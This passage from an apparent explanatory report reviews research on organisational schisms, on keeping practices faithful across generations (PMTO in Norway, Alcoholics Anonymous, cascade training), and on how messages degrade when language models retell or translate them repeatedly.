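Sutton and Chaves stress that the disagreement was 60 years old by then. The new factor was the central body's attempt to impose its view, and they argue that such attempts usually trigger splits. The Plymouth Brethren, for example, split in 1848 over who could take communion with whom. As their assemblies multiplied, pressure for a common rule grew, and an attempt to enforce one divided them into the Open and the Exclusive Brethren.

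An originator who tries to correct drift risks splitting the campaign. If half of the members have misunderstood its purpose, a firm restatement may bring some of them back, but it also shows the others that they disagree with the originator. Leaving the misunderstanding alone would keep the campaign together only until it had to act on the point in dispute.

### How often organisations split

Famous schisms are a biased sample, because historians write much more about churches that broke apart than about those that had a similar quarrel and stayed together. To find out how common splits are, researchers have to follow a whole population of organisations, including those that don't split.

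Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow published the first statistical study of this kind in 1988, covering American Protestant denominations from 1890 to 1980. Sutton and Chaves extended it to 1990 and added several denominations. Their sample covers 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations that had at least 1,000 members at some point. They recorded 68 schisms in 9,358 denomination-years (one denomination observed for one year), a rate of about 0.7% a year. If that rate were constant, a denomination would have roughly a 31% chance of splitting at least once in 50 years.

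Political organisations in more violent settings split more often. In *Why Split?*, Asal, Brown and Dalton (2012) studied 112 organisations that claimed to represent ethnic groups in the Middle East between 1980 and 2004, among them Kurdish, Palestinian and Shi'a organisations. They counted 52 splits in 1,649 organisation-years, or about 3% a year. Of the 112 organisations, 76 never split during the period, and ten split more than once. The Iraqi Communist Party split in five different years.

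Splits are therefore rare in any one year, even among organisations with serious internal disagreements. But these rates may be too low for a young and loosely organised movement, because Asal and colleagues' data cover only organisations that lasted at least three years, and the denominations had to be large enough to leave good records. *Denominational Schism* (Karacuka and Leroch, 2005) quotes Liebman and colleagues' definition of schism as the "successful formation of a new denomination" by a break from an existing one. Under this definition, a faction that left and collapsed within months might not appear in the figures, and neither would members who drifted away one at a time.

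### Size and central control

Liebman and colleagues found that size was the "most powerful single predictor of schism", in a passage that Karacuka and Leroch quote. Sutton and Chaves found the same effect with more data and more controls. In their final model, other things being equal,

*yearly rate of schism ∝ (number of members)^0.435*

A denomination with ten times as many members as another is about 2.7 times as likely to split in a given year. Ten separate denominations of 10,000 people would therefore have more schisms between them than a single one of 100,000, but far more people could leave in a split of the large one.

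Sutton and Chaves could not tell why larger denominations split more. Such denominations may contain a wider variety of people, or they may be harder to supervise. If variety were the reason, denominations with a distinct ethnic identity, which are presumably more uniform, should split less. They did split slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The risk of schism also depended on recent events. One year after a founding or merger, the estimated rate of schism was five times as high as one year after a previous schism, and the gap closed within about 20 years. Sutton and Chaves take this as evidence for their argument about central control, because foundings and mergers both ask congregations to accept a new, more distant authority. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they grouped mergers with foundings after finding no significant difference between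 the two, and the estimates for mergers alone pointed, if anything, in the opposite direction. The higher risk after foundings may simply reflect the fragility of new organisations.

More direct measures of central control did not predict schism. Denominations governed by bishops split about as often as those whose congregations govern themselves, and changes in the number or centralisation of national offices made no detectable difference. Sutton and Chaves warn that their sample left out the most centralised churches, including the Catholic and Orthodox ones, where they would expect fewer schisms. Their dates for changes to national offices were also imprecise. So far, the evidence that enforcement triggers splits comes more from histories like that of the Methodists than from the statistics.

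### Rival leaders

Asal and colleagues, by contrast, found that leadership strongly affected whether an organisation split. They classed an organisation's leadership as factional if its leaders were competing with one another for control, then estimated the chance of a split in the following year.

| Chance of a split in a year | No competing leaders | Competing leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation did not use violence | 2.5% | 11.4% |
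| Organisation used violence | 6% | 24.4% |

When the analysis covered only each organisation's first split, competing leaders raised the chance of a split from 1.3% to 4.3%, and violence no longer had a significant effect. Whether the organisation was legal and how violently the state treated it made no significant difference in either analysis. Sutton and Chaves similarly found that wars, immigration and economic conditions had no apparent effect on schism, so the causes seem to be mostly internal in both settings.

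The two studies measured different aspects of leadership structure, so they don't show that it matters in the Middle East but not among American Protestants. Sutton and Chaves compared more and less centralised forms of government. Asal and colleagues compared organisations that had competing leaders with all the others, including those with one strong leader and those with weak or decentralised leadership. Their result shows the danger of having rival leaders, but not that concentrating power prevents splits.

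Competing leaders may be an early stage of a split more than a cause of one. If Ben is giving orders that contradict the organiser's, the campaign is already partly divided, and a full split a year later would not be surprising. But rivalry can also be stable, perhaps when each faction gets something from staying. Asal and colleagues cite research on Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, where organised factions helped to raise support and share out posts for decades without breaking up the party.

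### Which side is the real one

Neither dataset records what members thought they were fighting about. The psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher studied this by looking at how people on each side of a split justified themselves.

*When consensus fails* (Sani and Reicher, 1998) examines the split of the Italian Communist Party. In November 1989, three days after the Berlin Wall fell, party leader Achille Occhetto proposed to transform the party. In 1991 it divided into the Democratic Party of the Left and a group called Communist Refoundation. Sani and Reicher interviewed 26 members of the two successors. The members' arguments differed, but they all portrayed their own side as consistent with the old party's true identity and the other side as a departure from it.

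In all 68 schisms that Sutton and Chaves recorded among American Protestants, the new denomination similarly kept the family name, so people who left a Methodist church still called themselves Methodists. Handover fidelity would be hard to score in such a split, because each side would count as faithful only by its own test. A living originator can declare one side right, but that helps only with members who accept the originator's authority, which is often what the dispute is about.

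Disagreement over a group's identity does not always lead members to leave. In *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, Sani and Reicher (2000) analysed a video and a booklet made for a rally by Forward in Faith, a group opposed to women priests in the Church of England. The material presented women's ordination as a change to the church's essence that would cut it off from other Christians and alter its doctrine. It treated this as a threat to the church's existence, which members had to resist. Whether they should do so from inside or leave depended on whether they expected a chance to argue their case within the church. Sani and Reicher therefore link schism to two conditions, a perceived change of essence and a "lack of voice".

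*Should we stay or should we go?* tested a more detailed version of this idea on 211 church officials who opposed women's ordination. In its model, people who think the new rule changes something central to the group come to believe that the group's identity has been subverted. They then feel unable to voice dissent and stop seeing the group as a single unit, both of which make them want to leave. The officials' answers fit the model. But the study measured only intentions to leave, and people who have already decided to go might justify the decision by saying that nobody listens to them.

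*The dialectic of belonging* (Jagger, 2019) describes how the Church of England, which ordained its first women priests in 1994, allowed parishes to refuse women priests and to seek oversight from bishops who ordained only men. Such an arrangement can keep objectors in the same organisation, but the central body has to accept that its decision will not apply everywhere. The bus campaign could do something similar by letting Ben's group keep writing letters in its own name, though the council might then withdraw its offer.

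Some statistical evidence supports the importance of voice. Sutton and Chaves found that denominations in the main liberal federation of American churches split at a rate about 70% lower than comparable denominations outside it. Membership of conservative federations had no such effect, so Sutton and Chaves attribute the difference to the liberal churches' tolerance of disagreement. The 1988 study reported the same pattern, but it counted a denomination as a member throughout its history if it had ever belonged. Sutton and Chaves corrected this error.

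| | Size | Leadership structure | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Chaves (Protestant denominations) | Larger ones split more | No detectable effect of centralisation | Ethnic identity had no significant effect; liberal churches split less |
| Sani and Reicher (Church of England, Italian Communist Party) | Not examined | Dissenters who lack a voice are more inclined to leave | Each side sees itself as true to the group |
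| Asal and colleagues (Middle Eastern organisations) | Not examined | Competing leaders greatly raise the risk | Not compared, since all the groups were ethnic |

The sharpest disagreement is over identity. Sutton and Chaves argue that schisms cannot be reduced to theological or social differences and that organisational conflict is what matters. Sani and Reicher treat the argument over what the group is as central. Both could be right about different parts of the process. A quarrel over identity may explain why the southern Methodists found the Conference's decision intolerable, and the Conference's attempt to enforce it would explain why they left in 1846 and not in 1816. Neither pair's research can settle the question, because Sani and Reicher had no comparison group of organisations that argued about identity and stayed together, and the ethnic label in a church's name, which Sutton and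 Chaves relied on, is a poor measure of what its members believe.

### What a split leaves behind

A split can leave two groups that are each more uniform than the original. Suppose the bus campaign has 100 members, 40 riders and 60 opponents of the council. As before, 80% of the riders and 20% of the opponents would accept the compromise. That makes 44 people, so the organiser would lose a vote on it. If everybody who rejects the compromise leaves with Ben, the organiser has only 44 members, but all of them will follow the new instruction. Riders make up 73% of this group, compared with 40% of the old campaign and 14% of Ben's group.

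The organiser therefore has more control over fewer people. Whether this is an improvement depends on the aim. Forty-four reliable members may be plenty for a negotiation, but they can't stop the other 56 from antagonising the council under a very similar name.

If splits make groups more uniform, they should make another split less likely, at least for a while. The denominations fit this prediction, since both parent and breakaway groups rarely split again in the years after a schism. Asal and colleagues found the opposite, that a first split was strongly correlated with later ones. Some of their organisations may have had lasting weaknesses that a single split could not fix. Members may also have left for a mixture of reasons and taken their disagreements with them.

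In *Organizational Fragmentation and the Trajectory of Militant Splinter Groups*, Perkoski (2015) uses a dataset and fieldwork on Northern Ireland to argue that a militant splinter group's future depends on who joins it. Groups that attract hardliners on tactics and strategy are the most likely to become more radical. Groups whose members want different things tend to feud and are less likely to survive. Perkoski can't observe these preferences directly, so he infers them from how the parent organisation broke down.

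The outcomes of splits vary widely. Splits in the Irish Volunteers, founded in 1913, eventually produced at least a dozen organisations, several of which remained active despite repression and declining support. The three successors of the PFLP-EO, a Palestinian hijacking group, carried out only 17 attacks between them and were inactive within five years. *Splitting to Survive*, a study of why terrorist organisations split, notes that researchers have sometimes presumed breakaway groups are more violent, but that until recently they had done little to test this.

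Smaller groups may also be more active because, as Karacuka and Leroch argue, people cooperate more when others can see what each of them does. This fits the finding that the European canvassers did less when they expected more people to join them. Ben's forty followers might well work harder than they did as part of a hundred. That could help the original goal if both factions still want the buses, but the organiser now directs only one faction.

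### QAnon after its source went silent

QAnon is a conspiracy movement that formed around "Q", an anonymous user of online message boards. Its followers falsely believe that an elite cabal traffics children for sex and that Q was a government insider reporting on Donald Trump's secret war against it. Followers could read Q's public posts directly, although many relied on influencers to interpret them. According to Mapping Militants, a research project on militant organisations, Q stopped posting on December 8, 2020 and did not post again until June 24, 2022.

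The movement had already shown that it could act without instructions from Q. The Daily Dot points out that Q never told followers to go to the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Trump asked his supporters to come to Washington that day, and QAnon followers were among the rioters. KPBS (2021) reports that Twitter then banned 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, including those of Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, and the lawyer Sidney Powell.

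QAnon followers had expected Trump to have his enemies arrested, but on January 20 Joe Biden became president. Ron Watkins, who helped run the message board where Q posted, told people to "go back to our lives as best we are able" (The Christian Science Monitor, *With Trump gone, where will QAnon supporters go for inspiration?*). Many did not take this advice, and some settled on March 4 as the new date for Trump's return. Vice's *QAnon Isn’t So Sure Trump Will Magically Become President Again* describes influencers playing down the prediction because they might lose their standing if it failed too.

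No single successor emerged. The Daily Beast's *QAnon at a Crossroads as Leaders Try to Rein in the Crazy* describes followers looking to a loose collection of leaders, including Powell, who told a disappointed crowd that Trump would not get extra time in office to make up for Biden's term. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, reports that many followers turned to Flynn and that the movement took up local politics. The Wilson Center's *Transatlantic Convergence or Divergence?* finds no sign that QAnon was about to disappear in Germany, and explains that sympathisers there could easily combine Q's stories with other conspiracy theories.

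The new leaders had limited control over what their followers believed, and followers could turn on a leader who contradicted those beliefs. By January 2022, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) was reporting that QAnon supporters were furious with Flynn for calling their creed "total nonsense". Trump's own admirers had booed him for getting a COVID-19 booster.

Surveys suggest that beliefs hardly changed after Q fell silent. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* reports that 5% of Americans called themselves QAnon believers in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021, a difference that could be due to chance. The first survey took place well before Q's silence, so support may have risen and fallen in between. A better comparison is the belief that elites in government and Hollywood run a huge child-trafficking racket, which 35% held in October 2020 and 34% in May 2021. But nearly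 six times as many people held this belief as called themselves QAnon believers, and many of the movement's ideas are older than Q. Followers may have held their beliefs before they heard of Q, in which case Q's silence would have given them little reason to drop them.

QAnon went through the first three steps of a split: competing readings, failed predictions that exposed them, and rival authorities. The last step is less clear because there was no organisation to leave, and a follower could listen to both Flynn and his critics. An extremism researcher quoted in WHYY's *4 years after the Capitol riot, why QAnon hasn’t gone away* said the movement had "moved and splintered into various networks". Q's silence was probably only one cause of the splintering. The account stopped posting just after Trump lost the election, about a month before the bans. GNET, a research network on extremism and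 technology, connects the movement's "Balkanization" to those bans, which scattered followers across smaller platforms.

The Q account returned in June 2022 and posted six messages, then three more shortly before the November midterm elections. Vice reports that many doubted whether they were genuine. Just before the first June message, the message board changed how it generated the codes that identify its users but left Q's code unchanged. Someone also altered the ID on the first two posts after they appeared, which only the site's administrators could do. After 18 months away, the originator could no longer simply issue an instruction, because followers first had to decide whether it really came from Q, and only the people who ran the website had the evidence.

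## How some organisations have kept a practice constant over generations

Some practices have passed through many rounds of teaching without changing much or splitting into different versions. The best-measured is PMTO (Parent Management Training – Oregon Model), a programme that American psychologists developed for families of children with behaviour problems. Its therapists teach parents to encourage good behaviour, set limits, keep track of what the child is doing and solve problems without threats.

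In 1999 two Norwegian ministries decided to offer PMTO nationwide. *Scaling up an Empirically Supported Intervention with Long-Term Outcomes* (Askeland, Forgatch and colleagues, 2019) follows the programme over the next two decades. The developer's team trained the first generation of therapists. A national centre then chose ten of the best to form a national team, which took over the programme and oversaw the training of six more generations. Of the 521 people who began training between 1999 and 2017, 491 qualified.

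Each trainee had to submit four films of their own sessions with families, 1,964 in all. Raters marked every session out of nine for the therapist's knowledge of the method, organisation, teaching, support for the family and overall progress, and a trainee needed an average of at least 6.0 to pass. The scores therefore measure what therapists did with families, which an originator would usually care about more than how well the therapists remembered the manual.

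| Generation (year qualified) | Qualified, of those who started | With longer university training | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001) | 34 of 40 | 53% | 6.94 | 1.04 |
| 2 (2003) | 79 of 82 | 17% | 6.34 | 0.71 |
| 3 (2006) | 69 of 69 | 10% | 6.95 | 0.62 |
| 4 (2009) | 111 of 121 | 13% | 6.89 | 0.56 |
| 5 (2011) | 73 of 82 | 9% | 6.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 (2015) | 90 of 92 | 13% | 6.93 | 0.43 |
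| 7 (2017) | 35 of 35 | 18% | 7.03 | 0.41 |

Marion Forgatch, one of PMTO's founders and a co-author of the study, had predicted that the scores would fall with each generation because local trainers would not match the developer's team. The scores fell markedly only in the second generation and had recovered by the third. They fell slightly in the fourth and fifth. If every later generation had lost the same share as the second (about 9%), the seventh would have averaged roughly 4.0.

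The recovery is more impressive because the later therapists had less education. Most of the first generation had at least six years of university training and worked in specialist clinics. The government then moved the programme towards local services such as school counselling and child welfare, where most staff have a three-year degree.

It isn't clear why the second generation scored lower. The national team was teaching for the first time, which may fully explain the drop. But the developer had trained the leaders of the Norwegian rating team only that year, so the raters' inexperience could also account for part of it.

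### What kept the scores up

The national team picked only the most competent therapists from each generation to train and coach the next. About 60 people now do this work, compared with 314 active therapists. In the bus campaign, anyone who joins can recruit, so Ben can pass on his misunderstandings to Chloe as easily as what he got right. A Norwegian therapist who only just passed would treat families but probably wouldn't train anybody, so errors have fewer ways to spread.

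Each handover also involves 18 months of training, including 21 days of workshops and a day of group coaching every fortnight. Trainees must take at least five families through the whole programme, and their employers agree in writing to release them for at least 40% of their working time.

PMTO coaches watch films of the trainee's own sessions, whereas Ana has to rely on what Ben tells her about his visits to the neighbours. Ouchi found that control of behaviour was inconsistent from one level of a hierarchy to the next, and he blamed local variation. Filming removes some of that variation, because a coach in Bergen and a rater in Oslo can judge the same session by the same manual.

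Coaching continues after therapists qualify, with 16 days over the next two years and at least three days a year after that. To keep their certificates, therapists had to attend 85% of their supervision groups and submit two to eight filmed sessions a year (Tommeraas and Ogden, 2015, *Is There a Scale-up Penalty?*).

Certification also lets the team correct mistakes before they spread. Of the 502 trainees who submitted films, 75 failed at first. They received detailed written comments and offers of extra coaching, and could resubmit up to three times; all but 11 eventually passed.

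This depends on the raters, who could drift too. If therapists and raters had slowly changed their idea of a good session in the same way, the scores would have stayed level while the practice moved away from the original. To guard against this, raters train for about 40 hours, have to agree closely with reference scores, and do not mark therapists from their own region. They also take an annual test that the developer sets for raters in several countries. The developer can therefore influence the standard for every therapist in Norway by testing only the small group of raters.

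Nobody has tested these safeguards separately, so it is impossible to say which ones PMTO needed. They were also expensive, and the Norwegian government paid for the national centre through a fixed item in its budget. Askeland and colleagues accept that this made the work easier, but argue that money alone would not have produced so many competent therapists.

### How much the scores show

PMTO in Norway was closer to a hub, with the national team at its centre, than to a line of people who each taught the next. Askeland and colleagues number the seven generations of therapists by training intake. The founding members of the national team, whom the developer's team had trained, stayed in place for the first ten years, so a therapist in the fourth intake who learned from one of them was only two steps from the developer. Chloe, in the third generation of the bus campaign, is further than that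 from her organiser.

The pass mark also meant that nobody could qualify with less than 6.0, so the average could fall by at most 0.94 from its starting point. By the second generation it had fallen by nearly two thirds of that. A more serious decline would have led to more failures. The overall failure rate was low, but Askeland and colleagues do not say how many trainees in each generation failed at first. The 1,964 films are exactly four per qualified therapist, so the averages apparently leave out films that failed.

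Still, the pass mark can't explain the whole result. Therapists who only just passed would have averaged a little over 6.0, but the average was at least 6.8 in six of the seven generations.

All the scores come from certification, when therapists knew the films would decide whether they qualified. Askeland and colleagues say that scoring people later would cost too much without research funding, and they call for studies of whether practice drifts over a career. When the study ended, 64% of all the therapists who had qualified were still practising with a certificate, but only 24% of the first generation were. The standard deviation fell from 1.04 to 0.41, which may mean that practice was becoming more uniform, but could also mean that trainees and coaches had learned what raters like to see.

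Evidence from families is useful here because a child's behaviour doesn't depend on the raters' taste. Tommeraas and Ogden compared 59 children whose families had PMTO in an early trial, mostly from first-generation therapists, with 263 whose families had it during the national expansion, mostly from the second and third generations. They found no loss of effect, although other researchers had predicted that such programmes would lose between 25% and 50% of their effect when they expanded. Second-generation therapists, who had the low scores, treated 58% of the children in the larger group, so their lower scores may not have mattered much to families.

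That comparison also has weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned families to the two groups, and more than a quarter of eligible therapists contributed no cases. Tommeraas and Ogden work at the Norwegian centre that runs the programme, as do most of Askeland's co-authors. A much better test would have an outside team score old and new films side by side without knowing which were which.

A second programme, KEEP, offers some support. It trains foster carers and relatives who look after children, to prevent placements from breaking down. *Can Observation be a Pragmatic Measure of Fidelity?* describes how staff upload films of parent groups to a secure site, where expert coaches and local supervisors rate them as part of a weekly review.

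*Examining the equivalence of fidelity over two generations of KEEP implementation* compares group leaders trained by the developers with a second generation trained by those leaders. Raters who watched streamed sessions found no difference in fidelity between the two generations. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and two generations are too few to show whether small losses would add up.

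### Cascades with less observation

Many organisations that want to reach a lot of people quickly use cascade training, in which they train a group of trainers, who then train everyone else. Cascades are cheap, but often nobody from the organisation sees what the last group does.

*Making the Grade* (Kerwin and Thornton, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a reading programme in 38 primary schools in northern Uganda. Mango Tree, the Ugandan company that designed the programme, trained first-grade teachers directly in some schools. In others it trained government tutors, who then trained the teachers with the same materials and instructional videos. The remaining schools carried on as usual. The table gives each version's effect after a year, in standard deviations.

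| | Direct training | Cascade version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the names of letters | +1.01 | +0.41 |
| Reading overall | +0.64 | +0.13 |
| Writing overall | +0.45 | −0.16 |
| Support visits to each teacher per term | 5 | 2 |
| Cost per pupil | $19.88 | $7.14 |

None of the three effects of the cascade version was statistically reliable, although on some parts of the story-writing test its pupils did significantly worse than pupils in ordinary schools. Teachers in both versions spent about the same amount of time on reading, so an inspector who counted hours would have seen no difference between them. But pupils whose teachers were trained directly gained 4.5 times as much per hour of reading as pupils in ordinary schools, while pupils under the cascade gained only 1.6 times as much.

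The extra layer of trainers may explain only part of this. The cheaper version also had fewer visits, none of them from Mango Tree's own staff, and its classrooms didn't get the slates and wall clocks that the others received. Kerwin and Thornton tested each version as a whole package, so they can't separate the effect of the cascade from the effects of these other cuts.

Other evaluations show similar losses, but their evidence is weaker. In *Developing a Sustainable Antimicrobial Stewardship (AMS) Programme in Ghana*, a visiting Scottish team taught hospital staff about careful antibiotic use, and the staff's average quiz score at one hospital rose from 9.2 to 11.1 out of 13. When local staff passed the training on to colleagues, the average rose from 8.5 to 9.3. Only eight of these colleagues completed the second quiz, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

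*An evaluation of the implementation of cascade training for suicide prevention* (Gask, Coupe and Green, 2019) examined a course for health workers in Scotland. Ninety-seven facilitators, each with four days of preparation, trained 1,155 people in 148 sessions. Eighteen of the sessions covered only two of the course's four modules, a dilution that could be detected from a timetable. The study relied on interviews, so it can't show how well the facilitators taught the modules they did cover.

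A training cascade can also pass on some subjects and lose others. In one project, only the training on how to use textbooks seemed to reach more schools and teachers. The US aid agency MCC warned afterwards that a cascade "risks becoming a trickle approach".

A cascade can work when the trainers have enough support. *Cascade training for scaling up care for perinatal depression in primary care* describes a Nigerian programme in which senior health workers taught frontline staff to care for women with depression around the time of childbirth. The trainers taught with good fidelity, and six months later the staff retained most of what they had learned. *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* (Fixsen, 2025) describes a project in Bangladesh where early checks put the fidelity of community health workers at between 30% and 60%. After extra support, it rose to between 86%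 and 93%. Without the checks, the organisers might not have known that the workers needed help.

Few programmes make such checks. Fixsen and colleagues searched for studies that had measured fidelity at least twice during an experiment and found 17 articles. PMTO is therefore unusual, and its results are a poor guide to what happens in organisations that never check fidelity.

### Alcoholics Anonymous

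Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has kept its practice recognisable for about 90 years without films, raters or certificates. Bill Wilson and Bob Smith founded it in Ohio in 1935 to help people stop drinking, and by its own estimate it now has about two million members. They follow the Twelve Steps, which include admitting that they are powerless over alcohol and making amends to people they have harmed. The last step includes carrying the message to other alcoholics, so recruitment is part of the practice.

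New members of Alcoholics Anonymous usually choose a sponsor, a more experienced member who takes them through the twelve steps and often has a sponsor too. These links form a long recruitment chain, and almost nobody in it today ever met the founders, Bill Wilson and Bob Smith. Sponsors need no qualification, and no one checks what they say in private.

However, newcomers do not have to rely on their sponsor's version of the steps, because they can read them in *Alcoholics Anonymous*, the 1939 book that members call the Big Book. Many groups also read from it aloud at meetings. Every generation can start from the same text instead of the previous generation's memory of it. Easy access to the original had a similar effect in the copying experiment at Wuhan University, and AA has the further advantage that members look at the text out of habit, even when they do not suspect a mistake. Newcomers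 also hear from many other members at meetings, any of whom may contradict a sponsor with odd ideas.

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has made its text very hard to change. Later editions of the Big Book replaced many of the personal stories but left the main chapters almost unchanged. In 1976 AA's annual conference resolved that any change to the Twelve Steps would need the written consent of three quarters of its groups worldwide.

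The organisation has very little power to enforce the text. Under its Twelve Traditions, the principles for running groups, each group is autonomous except in matters that affect other groups or AA as a whole, and leaders "do not govern". In 2011 the office that lists AA meetings in Toronto removed from its list two agnostic groups that had rewritten the steps to leave out God. The groups kept meeting, and the office listed them again in 2017 after a complaint to a human rights tribunal.

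AA groups differ even though they share a text. In the early 1990s the psychologists Montgomery, Miller and Tonigan gave questionnaires to members of several American groups, who described quite different social climates. A study of AA in eight countries, which the sociologist Klaus Mäkelä and colleagues published in 1996, found the same steps and traditions everywhere but much local variation in how members used them. Some Mexican groups, for example, run round the clock and house drinkers on the premises.

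The evidence on AA is much thinner than the evidence on PMTO. AA keeps no scores, and its members' anonymity makes it hard to observe. The text has stayed constant, and the outline of the practice seems to have as well. But nobody knows how closely a sponsor's advice today resembles what Smith told newcomers in 1935. The steps also leave room for interpretation, most famously by referring to God "as we understood Him". Two members can hold very different beliefs and both follow the text, so AA may appear faithful partly because it asks members to agree on only a few points.

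### Fidelity without control over new actions

PMTO and AA both preserve a practice by comparing what people do with a fixed standard, which is a rating manual in PMTO and a book in AA. This doesn't pass on a new instruction, because the standard doesn't include it yet. Even if members of the bus campaign read the founding leaflet aloud at every meeting, somebody would still have to tell them about the compromise.

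Therapists can be faithful to a practice and still resist direction. Norway's first generation learned from the developer's own team and had a high average score, but Askeland and colleagues report that some of them, after qualifying, refused to follow the quality rules or accept their assigned coach. The national team responded by specifying the personal qualities it wanted in recruits and taking a more active part in choosing them. Later generations may therefore have been easier to direct partly because the team had stopped admitting people who were likely to object.

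The national team can introduce something new by revising the manual, explaining the change in coaching groups and withholding certificates from therapists who ignore it. Its therapists are also paid staff whose employers have signed agreements. But researchers have scored only how well therapists carry out the established method, so there is no comparable evidence on whether they would follow an unexpected order.

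The programme's developer has less control over it than the national team in Norway does, because the plan from the start was to hand over authority. When the developer renamed the programme GenerationPMTO in 2017, the Norwegians kept the old name.

In AA, even a founder could not count on members to take up a new idea. Wilson wrote the Traditions, which told AA to stay out of outside causes, and published them in 1946. He spent years winning members over with articles and speeches before an international convention adopted them in 1950. In the 1960s he became convinced that niacin, a form of vitamin B3, helped alcoholics, and he began promoting it to doctors in AA. According to AA's own biography of Wilson, its board arranged in 1967 for all enquiries about the vitamin to go to a separate office, so that his personal interest would not involve the fellowship.

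## Chains that pass through AI models

People can now use chatbots for some of the retelling. Ana might ask one to shorten the organiser's email before she sends it to Ben, and Ben might ask another to turn her summary into a friendly note for Chloe. The message Chloe reads has then passed through two language models, the systems behind chatbots, as well as two people.

A language model works from the full text of a message, so it can't forget details before passing it on, as a person can. But in experiments, models lose and change much of what they pass on.

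### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retell texts 100 times in a row. At each step the model received only the latest version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran 100 chains for each text.

One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 details that the researchers tracked. By the end, the average version had shrunk to about 50 words and kept 8.8 of the details (34%). Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, some of it immediately. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one retelling. The lost details did not return when the researchers asked the model to write up the final version for a human reader.

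The early losses matter most for recruitment, because few chains of recruits come close to 100 retellings. If half of the hedges are lost in each retelling, about one in eight is left after three. The people who passed on forecasts by voice message dropped the same sort of information just as readily, so a chatbot may not help Ben keep the part of the message he is most likely to leave out.

The model also pulled texts towards a middling level of confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their confidence scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 retellings, the scores averaged about 4.4 and lay within 0.6 points of one another. Graeber and colleagues found that human retelling also made doubtful forecasts seem more reliable and confident ones less so. This casts doubt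 on the contrast Ghafouri and Ferrara draw with human chains, in which they say information usually degrades in one direction.

The model differed from people more clearly in how it handled emotion. The most excited of several posts about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale. In another set of posts, anger, anxiety and joy usually remained recognisable to the language model that did the scoring, but only 4% of the disgusted posts still read as disgusted, and most had become hopeful. The rewrite for a human reader then changed the posts' emotions more than the 100 retellings before it. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27% at that step, and the share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful too.

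When people passed messages about triclosan and nuclear energy along a chain, the messages became more alarming. A furious appeal from the organiser might therefore reach Chloe as gentle encouragement if a chatbot wrote the last version, or as something angrier than the original if Ben wrote it.

When a text contained several arguments, they seemed to crowd one another out. Ghafouri and Ferrara used texts with four arguments each, about either apartment buildings or a controversial campus speaker. The more persuasive arguments kept 25% of their content and the weaker ones 14%. When each argument was passed on alone, the gap almost disappeared. Neither side of the debates had a consistent advantage. If the same happens to the organiser's email, Chloe will hear the strongest reason for saving the buses and little about the others.

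### What human readers made of the results

For each kind of text, about 200 people read either the original or the version that came out of the chain.

| | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the libraries answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Credibility of the tentative sweetener text (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Credibility of the certain sweetener text (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
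| Campus text gives both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Restrained personal post feels genuine (1–7) | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Intense personal post feels genuine (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Readers found the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals. Ghafouri and Ferrara see a risk that people will trust such polished texts too much. But the two researchers had deliberately made the originals extreme, so readers may simply have preferred a normal tone. The retold personal posts seemed less genuine, which could weaken an appeal from one neighbour to another.

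Support for the library plan and for inviting the speaker did not change significantly, so an organiser who wants only general goodwill might lose little. But only 1% of those who read the retold story could name the councilman who had voted against the libraries, and an instruction to leave Councillor Hale alone depends on this kind of detail.

### Translation and other tasks

Omissions are more clearly errors in translation than in summarising, because a translation should keep everything. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 loops through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation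 for a collision with a large rock, and there was an explosion. This is mutation more than dilution, because the final story is nearly as detailed as the first.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the language. When Llama translated news, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, possibly because the model was trained on less Thai. Chains that mixed several models and languages lost accuracy about as fast as Mistral alone did through Thai. After ten loops of the mixed chains, or 30 to 50 translations, only 5% to 8% of the factual statements still agreed with the original.

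Mohamed and colleagues slowed these losses by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two loops and then held steady. Stricter instructions also helped. The organiser could use both methods when writing to Ana, but cannot control the settings of Ben's chatbot.

An earlier study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), showed that the task affects how a text changes along a chain. The researchers ran 50-step chains in which models rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. They measured properties such as length and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), then fitted a straight line to predict each property's final value from its initial one. The arithmetic is the same as for human messages that drift towards prior belief,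 but the researchers call the end point an attractor. If 20% of a text's original distance from the attractor remains after a chain, the strength of the pull is 0.8.

Models pulled texts most strongly when continuing them and least when rephrasing them, so they seem to impose more of their own tendencies when they have more freedom. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing, but the models' ranking by toxicity could change along the chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Choosing a model for a chain by testing a single retelling can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

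Perez and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which a language model favoured negative information much as people do. The calming effect in Gemini's chains may therefore be specific to that model or its instructions.

### The wording of the instruction

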